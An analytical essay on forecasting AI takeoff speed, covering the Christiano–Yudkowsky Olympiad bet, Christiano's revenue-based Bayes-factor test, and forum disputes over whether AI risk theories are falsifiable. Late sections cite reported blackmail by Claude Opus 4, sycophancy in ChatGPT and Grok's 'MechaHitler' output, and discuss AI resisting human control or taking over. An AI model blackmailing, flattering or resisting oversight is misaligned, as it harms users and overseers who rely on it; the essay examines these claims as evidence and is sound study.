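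In 2024 a Google system reached silver level with 28 points out of 42, though it took longer than contestants are allowed. Shortly before the 2025 contest, with the deadline close, traders on the Manifold prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* gave gold a 45 per cent chance. Christiano wrote on the same page that he would concede only if the AI existed by 15 July, submitted a single proof for each problem and earned its medal without partial credit. He also ruled out running a hundred systems and reporting only the best.

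Google and OpenAI each announced a gold that July. Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025) that both companies' models solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth, scoring 35 points, exactly the gold threshold. Both were general language models that wrote their proofs in words, not in a formal proof language. OpenAI's proofs were much harder to read than Google's. Mowshowitz also quotes a record of forecasters' median date for a gold medal, which was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 in July 2022 and 2026 by July 2024.

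The market later resolved in Yudkowsky's favour, and a comment under the 2022 post reports that Christiano confirmed the result. Mowshowitz thought it was not clear-cut, because much of Christiano's doubt had been about the hardest problem, which no AI solved in 2025. Just before the contest, Christiano had explained what he thought was wrong with his forecast. He said that people tend to overrate the difficulty of tasks in their own field, and he had competed in the Olympiad himself. He also said that Yudkowsky had been free to pick the question on which they differed most, and that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He had thought that if an AI won gold at all, it would probably be a more traditional theorem prover in a year when the threshold for gold was low.

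### What a factor of two supports

The stated figures give a Bayes factor of 0.16/0.08, or 2, in Yudkowsky's favour. Christiano called this one bit of credit, since a bit is a doubling of the odds. If no AI had won gold, the factor would have been 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour, which is roughly an eighth of a bit.

But that compares two forecasters, not two theories of takeoff. Christiano said in advance that a gold medal might move his probability of a fast takeoff from 30 per cent to 50, because it would suggest that engineering effort and social factors limit progress more than the steady growth of models does. Going from odds of 3:7 to even odds takes a Bayes factor of about 2.3. Combined with his overall forecast of 8 per cent for a gold medal, this implies that he gave one a chance of about 13 per cent if takeoff would be fast and 6 per cent if it would be slow. To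 be consistent, he should have lowered his probability of a fast takeoff from 30 per cent to about 28 if the deadline had passed without a gold medal.

That is a large shift for a bet that, by his own account, tested few of the points in dispute. Theorem-proving had no trend to extrapolate, and both men were hopeful about similar methods. Little money had gone into the field, so a jump there would be weak evidence about crowded fields. The bet mostly tested how fast AI would improve at mathematics.

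A gold medal can be evidence of quick progress without being evidence of a fast takeoff, as some made-up numbers show. Suppose an AI has a 30 per cent chance of gold if general progress is quick and a 3 per cent chance if it is slow. If quick progress is equally likely before a fast or a slow takeoff, a gold medal doesn't change the odds between them. If quick progress has a 40 per cent chance before a fast takeoff and a 20 per cent chance before a slow one, the chances of gold are 13.8 and 8.4 per cent. The Bayes factor is then 1.6, which would raise Christiano's 30 per cent for a fast takeoff to about 41. By July 2025, many other results had also shown that progress was quick, so the medal added less than it would have alone.

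How the companies won also matters, and their progress looks fairly gradual. The best AI score rose from 28 to 35 in a year. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems happened to be no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything any system had managed. OpenAI's success owed something to a small team and a research idea that few colleagues believed in, which is a little like a prototype developed outside the main effort. But Google matched OpenAI's score at the same contest by a somewhat different method, so the idea did not put OpenAI ahead. Christiano had also said that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 per cent to 40. The result supports that change much better than it supports the move to even odds on takeoff.

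While discussing the terms, Christiano guessed that most people working in deep learning would put the chance of gold higher than Yudkowsky's 16 per cent, though he thought most AI academics would probably side with him. He admitted that this made him uneasy about the bet, because he would have preferred Yudkowsky to hold the unusual position, and many people who expected a gradual takeoff could have taken Yudkowsky's side.

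## Christiano's test by AI revenue and Byrnes's reply

The Olympiad bet compared two forecasters on a question that did little to distinguish their theories. In 2023 Christiano proposed a more direct test of takeoff, which anyone can run using published figures. He wrote that most people in the dispute expect growth to become explosive eventually, so they differ over how much economic impact AI will have before then. On the slow-takeoff view, general AI systems will be earning tens of trillions of dollars a year by the time AI can double world output annually, while on the fast-takeoff view they will be earning less, and Christiano wanted to know how much less. He used AI's revenue rather than total output because on both views AI has a large effect on total output only near the end.

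### The arithmetic

Christiano said he didn't know how much a believer in fast takeoff would expect AI to be earning when takeoff starts, so he used a very wide range, from $10 million to $10 trillion a year. The low end represents ten people in a basement whose invention takes off before they have sold much. The high end is just below what slow takeoff predicts. He spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, so each of the six tenfold steps in the range gets a one-in-six chance. For example, fast takeoff is as likely to start while AI earns between $10 million and $100 million a year as while it earns between $100 million and $1 billion.

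Suppose revenue passes $1 billion and takeoff has not begun. Two of the six steps have gone by. Fast takeoff gave this outcome a probability of 4/6. Slow takeoff gave it a probability of 1, because on that view revenue always gets this far first. The Bayes factor is 1 ÷ (4/6), or 3/2 in favour of slow takeoff. At $100 billion four steps have gone by, fast takeoff gave that a probability of 2/6, and the factor is 3. For any yearly revenue R within the range, in dollars,

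Bayes factor for slow takeoff = 6 / (13 − log₁₀ R),

where the 13 comes from the upper end, $10 trillion being 10¹³ dollars. The factor of 3 includes the earlier 3/2, so someone who had already counted the first billion should multiply by only 2 more on reaching $100 billion.

This calculation looks rigged, because until a takeoff comes it can only count against the fast version. Christiano anticipated this objection and answered it with an example. Alice thinks the world will end at time 1. Bob thinks it is equally likely to end at any moment between 0 and 1. As long as the world goes on, Bob's view inevitably becomes less likely. If the two views start with equal credence, Bob's has dropped to a third by the halfway point and to about 9 per cent by time 0.9.

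Bob can't fairly complain about losing a little credence, because that likely small loss was balanced beforehand by a small chance of a large gain. If the world had ended in the first half, his credence would have risen to 1, though people would have had little time to use that evidence. Similarly, a takeoff that began while AI was earning $50 million a year would have immediately refuted slow takeoff.

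Reaching a given level of AI revenue without a takeoff is itself an observation, and anyone who thought a takeoff might well come sooner gave that outcome a lower probability. The example therefore also corrects part of the picture of two worlds that look the same until everyone is dead, although gradual progress may look the same in both.

One participant in the discussion took Christiano to be saying only that Yudkowsky had thought AGI might arrive by now. Christiano answered that he wasn't sure their predicted dates differed much. In 2010 he had put the chance of transformative AI by 2023 at about 5 per cent. His test measures time by AI revenue, so ten years in which AI earned nothing would not have counted.

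### AI revenue in late 2026

Christiano meant to count what he called general and giant deep-learning systems, the sort that become much more valuable with more computing power. Chatbots and coding agents clearly qualify, but a spam filter doesn't. He guessed that such systems would earn about $1 billion in 2023 and reach $10 billion within two or three years, or sooner.

The narrowest useful count includes only OpenAI and Anthropic. Journalists usually report their annualised revenue, which Epoch AI's *AI companies* defines as recent revenue, such as the last month's, extrapolated over a year. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the two companies' combined annualised revenue at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. Anthropic's had risen to about $81 billion by the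 end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months before, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). The total is about $131 billion, for which Christiano's formula gives a Bayes factor of 3.2.

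Adding the two figures is not quite right, because the companies count revenue differently. When a customer buys Anthropic's models through a cloud company such as Amazon, Anthropic counts the whole sale, whereas OpenAI counts only its share of some comparable sales. This barely matters on a logarithmic scale. Even if a quarter of Anthropic's figure belonged to its partners, the factor would fall only from 3.2 to 3.1.

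Annualised revenue also exceeds what a fast-growing company has earned so far. Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share* reports from the company's prospectus that Anthropic took in $33.24 billion in the nine months to September. The quarterly figures in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) imply about $22 billion for OpenAI over the same months. If both companies hold their latest pace through December, they will have earned roughly $88 billion in 2026, which gives a factor of 2.9.

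Wider counts of AI revenue raise the factor. The whole market for generative AI was approaching $200 billion a year in August, on an estimate that You and Bye cite, which would make the factor 3.5. The widest count comes from Bernstein and Cummings (2026), who think AI is a bubble. In *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues*, they report that companies will need between $2.4 trillion and $3 trillion a year in additional AI revenue by 2030 to justify their spending. They call this five or six times what the companies make now on the most general assumptions, so current revenue would be between $400 billion and $600 billion. Some of that money has probably been counted twice, since what Anthropic pays for computing is another company's AI revenue. At $500 billion, the factor is 4.6.

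The choice of what to count moves the factor from about 3 to somewhat under 5. With a factor of 3.2, someone who began at even odds should now give fast takeoff a probability of about 24 per cent. Christiano's probability was 30 per cent in early 2022, a year in which OpenAI earned $28 million. Most of the revenue range still lay ahead, and growth through it since then should have lowered his probability to about 13 per cent. If he had first raised it to 50 per cent because of the Olympiad gold medal, as he said he might, and if the two pieces of evidence were independent, the revenue evidence would have lowered it again to about 25 per cent.

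The forecast by Christiano, the best-known supporter of slow takeoff, did well. OpenAI and Anthropic passed $10 billion a year in revenue during 2025, at the early end of his range. Their combined revenue has at least tripled every year since the start of 2024. That is faster growth than he expected in 2021, when he guessed that revenue from Codex would double each year. Slow takeoff doesn't require any particular growth rate, so this is only weak evidence against the theory.

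### How much the assumed spread matters

The choice of range matters much more than the accounting. Christiano accepted that, on his usual definition, AI revenue would have to reach about $100 trillion a year, roughly the size of today's world economy, to strictly settle the matter. He was willing to move the upper end of the range to that figure. He added that fast takeoff would already be considerably less plausible by $10 trillion, and that the world would by then be much better prepared for what came next.

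The table adds two spreads to his. One stops at $1 trillion, a strict reading of Yudkowsky's 2021 remark that trillions in AI revenue were all but prohibited. The other puts 90% of the probability between $1 trillion and $10 trillion and spreads the remaining 10% evenly below $1 trillion. Each entry is the Bayes factor in favour of slow takeoff once revenue reaches the level shown.

| Where fast takeoff puts AI revenue when takeoff begins | $1 billion | $100 billion | $131 billion | $500 billion |
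|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly from $10 million to $10 trillion | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| Evenly from $10 million to $100 trillion | 1.4 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Evenly from $10 million to $1 trillion | 1.7 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 17 |
| Nine tenths between $1 trillion and $10 trillion | 1.04 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.10 |

Raising the top to $100 trillion weakens the result but doesn't change its overall character. In the last row, a believer in fast takeoff who always expected AI to earn a trillion dollars first has had almost no reason so far to lower their credence, and would have almost none until revenue was well past a trillion. By $5 trillion the factor would be 3.7, nearly all of it from the last part of that rise. We therefore can't use Christiano's test to work out how much credence fast takeoff should have lost unless we know what its supporters expected. The third row comes closest to answering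 this for Yudkowsky, and it counts most against him, but his passing remark doesn't support a figure as precise as 5.7.

Even a factor of 3.2 barely affects someone who starts out nearly sure, since it lowers a credence of 99 per cent only to 97. A participant sympathetic to Yudkowsky made this point, suggesting that he could accept all the evidence and still hold fast takeoff as his main hypothesis. Christiano replied that factors of about two are as much evidence as people normally get when they choose between realistic views of a messy subject. Ten of them lower 99.9 per cent to 50. Someone who dismisses a couple every few years will never notice the total, and he wanted to know at what point people with this view would become less confident. I think he was right to ask, though this is a criticism of how people hold the theory rather than of the theory itself.

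### The half-life of tritium

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who leaned towards fast takeoff, thought the procedure was invalid. He expected AGI to work quite differently from today's language models and did not regard them as early versions of it. In his view, Christiano was therefore asking how much money a certain kind of ordinary software would make. Byrnes said his belief in fast takeoff was no more relevant to that question than his belief in plate tectonics.

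He offered an analogy from physics. Tritium is a radioactive form of hydrogen, and half of any sample decays in about 12 years. A physicist can use conservation of energy to work out how much energy the products of the decay must carry in total, but not how long the decay will take. To predict the half-life, the physicist uses other parts of nuclear physics, and doesn't trust conservation of energy any less because it didn't help.

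A critic could treat the conservation of energy as Christiano treated fast takeoff. The law implies no particular half-life, so the critic spreads the probability evenly over half-lives on a logarithmic scale, from a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second) to the age of the universe, a range of more than 32 tenfold steps. A half-life of between ten and twenty years would then have a probability of less than 1 per cent under the law, and a student who had guessed that range would have outscored the law by a factor of about a hundred. This absurd result comes from the spread, which the critic invented. Learning that energy is conserved doesn't change what anyone should expect the half-life to be, so any given half-life is as probable with the law as without it, and the Bayes factor is 1.

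Byrnes is right that a theory can leave a question unanswered without spreading probability over every possible answer. Its supporters can answer the question from their other knowledge, which may be quite definite. Byrnes asked Christiano to distinguish the theory from the broader worldview it belongs to. He would estimate AI revenue from what the systems can do and how big the relevant markets are, and he objected to having a range from $10 million to $10 trillion attributed to him.

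His second argument concerned the lower end of the range. The translation industry was supposedly worth $60 billion a year, and tourists had been using free machine translation since the 1990s even though it was terrible. With that much work available in a single industry, he argued, nobody sensible could have expected revenue from AI short of AGI to stay below $1 billion forever. He admitted that he was arguing this in hindsight. If he is right, both sides always expected AI revenue to reach $1 billion, so the fact that it did is not evidence for either view.

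The formula can account for that objection by starting the range at a higher revenue. Starting at $1 billion instead of $10 million leaves four tenfold steps and lowers the factor at $131 billion from 3.2 to 2.1. If the first $60 billion had been equally obvious, the factor would fall to 1.2. But the translation example doesn't support going that far, because Byrnes claimed only that AI could take a significant chunk of the low-quality end.

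Christiano said that, before anyone had tried, it was not at all obvious that a system trained to imitate human writing could handle customer support or be of real help to programmers, so he needed to spread his probability broadly over where its abilities would stop. Byrnes agreed that people whom language models had surprised should change their views. But he thought the surprise should come from watching what the models do, and that $1 billion in revenue added nothing to it because it was tiny beside an information-technology industry of more than a trillion dollars. That was a fair remark in 2023, but OpenAI and Anthropic are now earning $131 billion together, about an eighth of that trillion.

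### Where the improbability sits

Christiano replied that a theory of takeoff speed, unlike a theory of AGI, has to make predictions about earlier AI. If systems short of AGI transform the world economy first, then takeoff was slow, whatever AGI does afterwards. So anyone who predicts a fast takeoff also predicts that earlier systems will *not* do this. As AI revenue grows from $1 billion to tens of trillions, that prediction must become less likely at some point. Christiano allowed that this might happen only in the last step, from $1 trillion to $10 trillion, in which case we would learn nothing until revenue got there. But he asked what principle would make an impact of $1 trillion possible and one of $10 trillion impossible.

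The comparison with tritium fails because slow takeoff, which is the denial of fast takeoff, implies a good deal about AI revenue. Neither conservation of energy nor its denial implies anything about tritium's half-life, so the half-life can't favour either. Byrnes can reasonably reject the even spread, but he has no grounds for a Bayes factor of exactly 1 at every level of revenue.

Byrnes, however, defined fast takeoff as less than two years between the time when it is common knowledge how AGI algorithms work and the time when AI transforms everything. Language models could double world output over four years, somebody could then discover how to build AGI, and AI could transform everything within the next eighteen months. This would be a slow takeoff by Christiano's test but a fast one by Byrnes's definition. On that definition, the theory predicts almost nothing about language-model revenue,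 so Byrnes's reply holds. But a theory that allows an economic transformation before AGI is different from the one Christiano was testing.

Another participant defended Yudkowsky with a similar distinction, between a weak sort of thinking that never grows into general intelligence and a strong sort that does. If this is right, revenue measures how much the weak sort can earn. The participant said that Yudkowsky had never claimed to be certain of that amount and could raise his estimate without doubting that the divide exists. Christiano replied that he had seen only vague accounts of this divide and wanted a list of tasks that the weak sort could not do. Without such a list, a believer can look at each new achievement afterwards and deny that it involved real thinking, and he suspected that people could keep doing this until the end of days.

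Christiano and Byrnes are each partly right. High revenue is only weak evidence against a divide between weaker and stronger kinds of AI. But a divide leads to a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense only if the weaker kind also fails to transform the economy, and revenue is direct evidence about whether it does. Ngo found the same problem in the old argument about self-improvement, where the central claim could still hold after the forecast based on it lost a premise.

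Byrnes eventually said that the weak sort, systems based on language models, would probably level off at a point where they mainly assist clever people and don't replace them. He thought they could not keep inventing new concepts and building on them without going wrong. He did not give most of his reasons, and he added that he could be totally wrong. He compared the economic effect he expected to that of the internet, the car or the printing press. This is a definite prediction about the years before the threshold, and it is better than any probability distribution over dollar amounts because other people can check it against what the systems do. The AI systems that now do research mathematics already make the predicted limit on ability look doubtful, but AI revenue is still well below the level of the internet, so the economic ceiling has not been disproved.

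Christiano thought the most realistic way to believe in fast takeoff without predicting anything about existing systems was to expect AGI very soon, leaving earlier AI too little time to transform the economy. Recent growth makes this version easier to test. If revenue kept tripling every year from $131 billion, it would pass $1 trillion in under two years and $10 trillion in about four, so takeoff would have to begin within roughly four years to happen below the upper end of Christiano's original range. Few people would forecast such growth with any confidence. OpenAI's annualised revenue didn't grow at all in October and November, and Dina notes that Anthropic's quarterly growth had already slowed from 144 per cent to 47 per cent. A lasting stall somewhere below $1 trillion would fit Byrnes's plateau well. It would also halt any updating under Christiano's formula, which counts only new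 highs, and proponents of slow takeoff would have to explain why revenue had not reached the tens of trillions.

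## Whether a theory that makes no early predictions should lose credence: disputes of 2023 to 2026

Byrnes used the example of tritium's half-life to argue that a theory can leave a question unanswered without losing credence. The same issue came up in three other disputes between 2023 and 2026. These were mostly about a broader claim than fast takeoff, namely that advanced AI will have goals of its own and will kill everyone. The participants often switched between the questions of how fast AI will improve and what goals it will have, although evidence about one can be nearly worthless for the other.

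### One theory for the present and the future

In 2023 Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, commented on *How do you feel about LessWrong these days*, a post on the forum where much of the argument over takeoff has taken place. He complained that influential ideas there made no testable predictions about AI before takeoff. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, replied that he expected AI to look great until it exploded, and that this was a core part of the argument that the problem is hard.

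Turner answered that "anything can happen before the explosion" is a weakness in a theory, and that people should drop such a theory if a rival covers both present and future AI and assigns more probability to what we actually see now. Habryka thought that his model and Turner's would probably make the same short-term predictions, so short-term evidence would favor neither. Evidence that could distinguish them would come later, when everyone might be dead. He thought this was unfortunate but consistent with Bayes' rule. He also said he would count it against his view if people were still alive in 20 or 30 years.

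Another participant argued by analogy that if someone with a good theory of Go also dabbles in chess and predicts chess moves badly, the theory of Go shouldn't lose credence. On this view, the traditional worries about AI concern the period after AGI, so present systems fall outside their scope. The participant also accepted that good predictions about present AI shouldn't raise the theory's credence, and thought critics should attack the arguments themselves.

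Whether the comparison holds depends on how closely the truth about present AI is tied to the truth about its future. Suppose that what we have observed had a probability of 0.9 under a precise account of today's systems and 0.3 under a vague one, and that the prior probability of an explosion is 0.5. If the precise account is equally likely to be true whether or not an explosion is coming, the observation favours that account but leaves the probability of an explosion at 0.5. But if the precise account has a probability of 0.25 when an explosion is coming and 0.75 when one is not, the observation has a probability of 0.45 with an explosion coming and 0.75 without one. Credence in an explosion then falls to 0.375.

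Turner said that his views on AGI risk grew out of the model he used in ordinary research, and that they shifted from week to week as results came in. He listed several ideas about AI risk that he thought had already failed. One was that human goals are laborious and fragile to specify, which would have led him to expect great difficulty in making GPT-4 helpful. Another was that AI systems would struggle to reason about their own future outputs. Against this, he pointed to the success of Constitutional AI, in which a model judges whether possible training examples fit written principles and then trains on those that pass.

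Turner derived most of these failed predictions himself, after the event, from ideas he rejected. Habryka said he had never held a model that predicted the present would look very different. In Turner's best example, by his account, he and Habryka had both stated their expectations beforehand. Turner had expected that researchers could steer a network by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity while it runs. Habryka had not, and the method worked. Turner took the result as evidence against the idea that intelligence and the pursuit of goals come together.

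That is a reasonable test of a claim about AI goals. But none of Turner's examples concerned how quickly AI improves, so they barely change the odds between slow and fast takeoff. He was right that a unified theory can gain credence at the expense of a noncommittal one, but to apply this to takeoff speed, he would have needed a present-day result that believers in slow and fast takeoff predicted differently.

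### Predicting the endpoint but not the route

*MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (MIRI, 2024) set out the organisation's approach to communications after it shifted its priorities from technical research to policy, communications and governance. Matthew Barnett objected in the discussion under the post. He thought several people at MIRI put the chance of doom this century above 80 per cent unless the world paused AI development, while he put it below 20. He complained that they rarely made novel predictions about anything that would happen before then. He argued that a model good enough to support such sweeping claims should also yield some predictions that would help others check it.

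Barnett already knew Yudkowsky's answer, that endpoints are easier to predict than intermediate points, and called it a cop-out. Several participants defended it. One noted that we can predict the climate in 2100 but not the weather in two months. Barnett replied that this compares an average with a single event, and that the climate in 2100 should be compared with the climate in 2040. Another participant gave the example of an Atlantic ocean current that might collapse at any time before 2095, with a median date of 2050. On those figures, the current has about a 60 per cent chance of still flowing in 2040 but less than a 5 per cent chance in 2100, so its state in 2100 is easier to predict.

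The same participant gave a simpler case. A radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute might decay at any moment, but it has only about one chance in a billion billion of lasting an hour. Barnett accepted that such cases exist, but said that in chemistry we have strong reasons to expect a particular final state, and that he had seen no comparable argument for AGI.

The atom supports his answer better than it supports Yudkowsky's. Anyone who is sure that the atom will have decayed within an hour must also give it a 50 per cent chance of decaying in the first minute and a 97 per cent chance of decaying within five. It takes many atoms to test those figures well, and physicists know the half-life only because they have watched many decay. AI takeoff would be a single event, and nobody has measured anything like a half-life for it. An endpoint can be easier to predict than the route, but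 being confident of the endpoint takes some knowledge of the process, and that knowledge nearly always implies predictions about earlier stages.

Critics can still ask for predictions that a theory doesn't have to make. One participant pointed out that an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the earth can say beforehand where in the sky to look for it, but may not be able to say what colour it is. By the same standard, a believer in fast takeoff should be able to say something about how AI improves AI while that process is still weak, since that is what the theory is about, but doesn't have to forecast next year's chatbots.

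In the same discussion, Turner also argued that MIRI's staff seemed to have grown more confident over the years, and that if evidence had caused this, the opposite evidence would have lowered their confidence. So either the theory had been testable all along or their increased confidence was unjustified. Someone objected that a mathematician can learn a new theorem without observing anything. Turner agreed and said this was why he had written "empirical".

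A participant who shared much of MIRI's pessimism then said that watching other people give bad reasons for optimism and propose plans with visible flaws had changed their mind. From this they predicted that researchers would continue to lack a clear theory of how to make AI safe. Other people can check this prediction before the threshold, but it concerns the state of the research, so its success would be little evidence about how fast a takeoff will be.

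### Falsifiability as a relation between two theories

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who had recently left OpenAI, asked whether Barnett would make the same criticisms of him. Barnett said he wouldn't, because Kokotajlo had made detailed predictions about the next several years. Kokotajlo answered that his views resembled MIRI's but were less extreme. He did not expect the "sharp left turn", MIRI's term for a sudden broadening of an AI's abilities, to be particularly sharp. His record shows that someone can fear an AI catastrophe and still make early predictions, but he expected a less sharp turn than MIRI did, and the sharpness is what makes early predictions hard.

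After the two men had talked in person, Kokotajlo posted a summary of his position, in which he called falsifiability "a symmetric two-place relation". He argued that a theory can be unfalsifiable only relative to a rival that makes the same predictions, and that the rival is then equally unfalsifiable. In his view, critics who reject MIRI's theory as unfalsifiable should instead say that they think it less likely on other grounds and that they expect no evidence to change this soon.

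Another participant objected with three theories about the colour of the sky. They share the same reasoning but end differently:

- X: the sky is green.
- Y: the sky is not green.
- Z: the sky may be green or not green.

By the usual definition, X and Y are falsifiable and Z isn't, whatever it is compared with. Kokotajlo counts all three as falsifiable relative to one another, because their predictions differ. The objector thought theories with the same predictions should be called indistinguishable, as physicists say of some interpretations of quantum mechanics.

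Suppose the three theories start with equal credence and Z treats the two outcomes as equally likely. If the sky turns out to be blue, X drops to zero, Y rises to two thirds and Z stays at one third. The objector was right that no observation could have refuted Z. Kokotajlo was also right that evidence could still shift the odds between Y and Z, which here doubled in Y's favour.

Kokotajlo also asked which alternative to Z someone has in mind. If the alternative contradicts the shared reasoning but leaves the colour of the sky just as open, a blue sky doesn't favour either theory. If it contradicts the reasoning and predicts blue, a blue sky lowers Z's credence. A believer in fast takeoff can therefore ask the critic to name the rival theory. An uneventful run-up can support Christiano, who offered forecasts, but not someone who merely doubts that a threshold exists and has no view of the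 next few years.

The relation is less symmetric than Kokotajlo's phrase implies, because the two sides don't take equal risks. Suppose a committed theory gives gradual progress a probability of 0.9 and a noncommittal one gives it 0.5. If progress is gradual, the odds shift toward the committed theory by a factor of 1.8. If it isn't, they shift toward the noncommittal theory by a factor of 5. The committed theory therefore risks a larger loss in exchange for the chance of a long series of small gains.

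The objector's second example was the belief that Jesus will come again. His arrival tomorrow would confirm it, but his failure to arrive would not refute it, since he might come the day after. The same is true of any claim that something will happen some day or exists somewhere. *Falsificationism is false*, a blog post, gives the example of the claim that there is life on some other planet. A single discovery would prove it, but if there are infinitely many planets, no amount of searching could disprove it. "A fast takeoff will happen one day" has the same form, but its denial does not, so the two are not equally falsifiable in the usual sense.

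Kokotajlo replied that a believer presumably gives some probability to a takeoff happening tomorrow, so each day without one counts slightly against the belief. That is right, and the lost credence can add up, as it did for Bob in Christiano's example. But a believer can make the loss as small as they like by spreading the probability over a longer time. Someone who wants credit for expecting a takeoff soon can't also postpone the expected date whenever one fails to arrive.

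Kokotajlo also complained that MIRI had been treated unfairly. As he told it, MIRI had said that AGI was coming and would kill everyone, and everyone else had denied both. When AI improved, people conceded that AGI was coming but dismissed the rest of the claim as unfalsifiable. His complaint is fair against people who had expected AI to get nowhere, but Christiano had also expected AGI. Being right that AGI was coming gives MIRI a large Bayes factor against those who had ruled it out, but a factor of about 1 against gradualists such as Christiano.

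The objector looked for predictions in MIRI's first blog post, from 2007, which implied that an AI could earn money, be charismatic and prove the Riemann hypothesis, among other things. The objector thought these claims had held up very well but were not falsifiable, since an uncharismatic AI in 2025 would not show that no AI could ever be charismatic. People who doubted that machines could ever do such things should give MIRI some credit. But the post gave no date and described no route, so it does not also support a sudden takeoff.

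Another participant argued that the case for catastrophe might be impossible to test in advance even if it were true. For example, researchers could use small simulated worlds to test the claim that an AI which pursued almost any goal well enough would cause human extinction. But in a world that simple, they can write a formula for whether the simulated humans are dead and give the AI a large penalty if they are, or leave out the resources that would make power worth seeking. The test would then look reassuring whether or not the claim is true in the real world, where nobody can write such a formula.

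If this is correct, a reassuring result in a small simulation has a Bayes factor of about 1, and critics shouldn't count the absence of a successful test against the claim. The absence doesn't support the claim either, since a false claim would be just as hard to test. Difficulty of testing is also a weaker excuse for claims about takeoff speed than for claims about extinction, because researchers can measure how much AI already helps with AI research without building a world in which anyone could die.

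### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In November 2025 Barnett renewed his criticism, writing with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. The three had founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work with AI, and they wrote partly because critics had told them their company would destroy the world. They treated Yudkowsky and Soares's book as the closest thing to a standard statement of the critics' case.

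Most of Barnett and colleagues' essay is about what AI will want. The book argues that training gives AI strange preferences that nobody can foresee, just as evolution gave humans a taste for ice cream. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution could adjust only the genome, which holds very little of what a brain learns, while training adjusts every parameter of a network directly. They think training is more like raising a child in a society that condemns lending at interest, where the child will very probably come to condemn it too.

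In an online appendix that the essay quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares cite the behaviour of present systems, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, xAI's Grok calling itself "MechaHitler" and ChatGPT becoming extremely sycophantic after an update. They write that these cases look like what their theory of alien drives predicts, and not like what the theory that AI is easy to make nice predicts. Barnett and colleagues answer that such behaviour is rare and that all of it is human, since Hitler was a person. Yudkowsky and Soares also call language models "noisy sources of evidence", because a model trained until it says it is friendly will say so whatever its goals are.

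One can consistently treat bad behaviour as strong evidence and good behaviour as weak evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that a model with alien drives misbehaves in one task out of 100 and a model with decent ones in one out of 1,000. One bad task favours alien drives by a factor of 10, while one good task favours decent drives by a factor of only 1.009. But good tasks are common, and if a thousand independent tasks all went well, together they would favour decent drives by a factor of about 8,500. So we can conclude little from a list of six alarming cases, or from the observation that such cases are rare, without an estimate of how many to expect among billions of conversations.

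Neither quoted passage names a result that would lower Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence, but one follows from what they wrote. If the list favours alien drives, then nobody being able to compile such a list would have counted against them. Yudkowsky and Soares would be much easier to hold to this if they stated in advance what rate of misbehaviour they expect from the next generation of models, and how low a rate would surprise them.

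Whether training explains away a model's friendliness depends on how likely someone thought such training was to work before they saw the result. Suppose a model with alien drives would seem friendly with probability 0.9 if companies could train it to seem friendly, and 0.1 if they couldn't. Someone who already knows that companies can do this should lose almost no credence in alien drives on seeing a friendly model. But someone who in 2015 thought there was only a 0.2 chance that companies could do this should have expected a friendly model with probability 0.26. If the probability was 0.9 under a rival theory, their odds for alien drives against that rival should have fallen by a factor of about 3.5. Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares failed to predict how easily people would get today's capable models to act friendly. If so, explaining the friendliness by training now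 doesn't reverse the credence their theory should have lost.

The essay treats two criticisms as one. It calls the theory unfalsifiable, but it also says that the theory would most naturally lead us to catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, which we rarely if ever do. If the theory really predicts that, it has been tested and has done badly. Barnett and colleagues say that the theory is either vague or was reinterpreted later, and that the result is the same. But the difference affects how much we should believe the theory, because a failed prediction is a reason to lower its credence, while vagueness mainly means that we haven't been given a reason to believe it.

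### The part of the book that concerns takeoff

Only one of the essay's arguments is directly about takeoff. The book describes a gap between the time before AI can kill everyone and the time after, and says that engineers will have to get things right on the first try because they can test their ideas only before the gap. Barnett and colleagues ask why anyone should expect such a sharp division. They place Microsoft midway between powerless agents and agents that could take over the world, since nobody could easily shut it down but it couldn't conquer anyone. They expect AI systems to spend time in the same middle region, where people can notice and correct problems, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

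People who believe in fast takeoff should expect a short period, or none, in which AI systems can resist human control in some circumstances but are still far from able to take over. If such a period lasts for years, belief in a sudden jump should fall. Neither the essay nor the passages it quotes give a length for this period.

Yudkowsky and Soares, however, say that their conclusion doesn't need a fast takeoff. In an appendix they compare AI to unfriendly dragons that people are trying to enslave. How quickly the dragons grow up hardly matters, they argue, because the mature dragons will roast everyone. Barnett and colleagues object that nobody has ever raised a dragon, so nobody knows whether slow growth would help. That is a fair criticism of the analogy. But a theory that predicts the same disaster after a slow or a fast takeoff doesn't favor either one, so evidence for or against the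 book's account of AI goals can't be used as evidence about takeoff speed.

A reader reposted the essay by Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum, where it drew replies. One commenter said that many arguments about AI risk are logical because the behaviour in question may not appear until AI is very capable. If a future system would logically bring certain risks, the commenter argued, it is silly to answer that there is no empirical evidence. Another thought the essay's account of training was wrong. This commenter said that engineers do adjust every parameter, but through a simple rule for scoring and updating that would easily fit into DNA, so they have much less fine control than Barnett and colleagues claim.

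The first of these replies is right in principle. Fermi, for example, could deduce from theory what a larger nuclear pile would do. But a deduction is only as reliable as its premises, and Fermi had established his by measurement. An argument about future AI needs premises about how AI behaves, and people who rely on those premises should be able to say where they got them.

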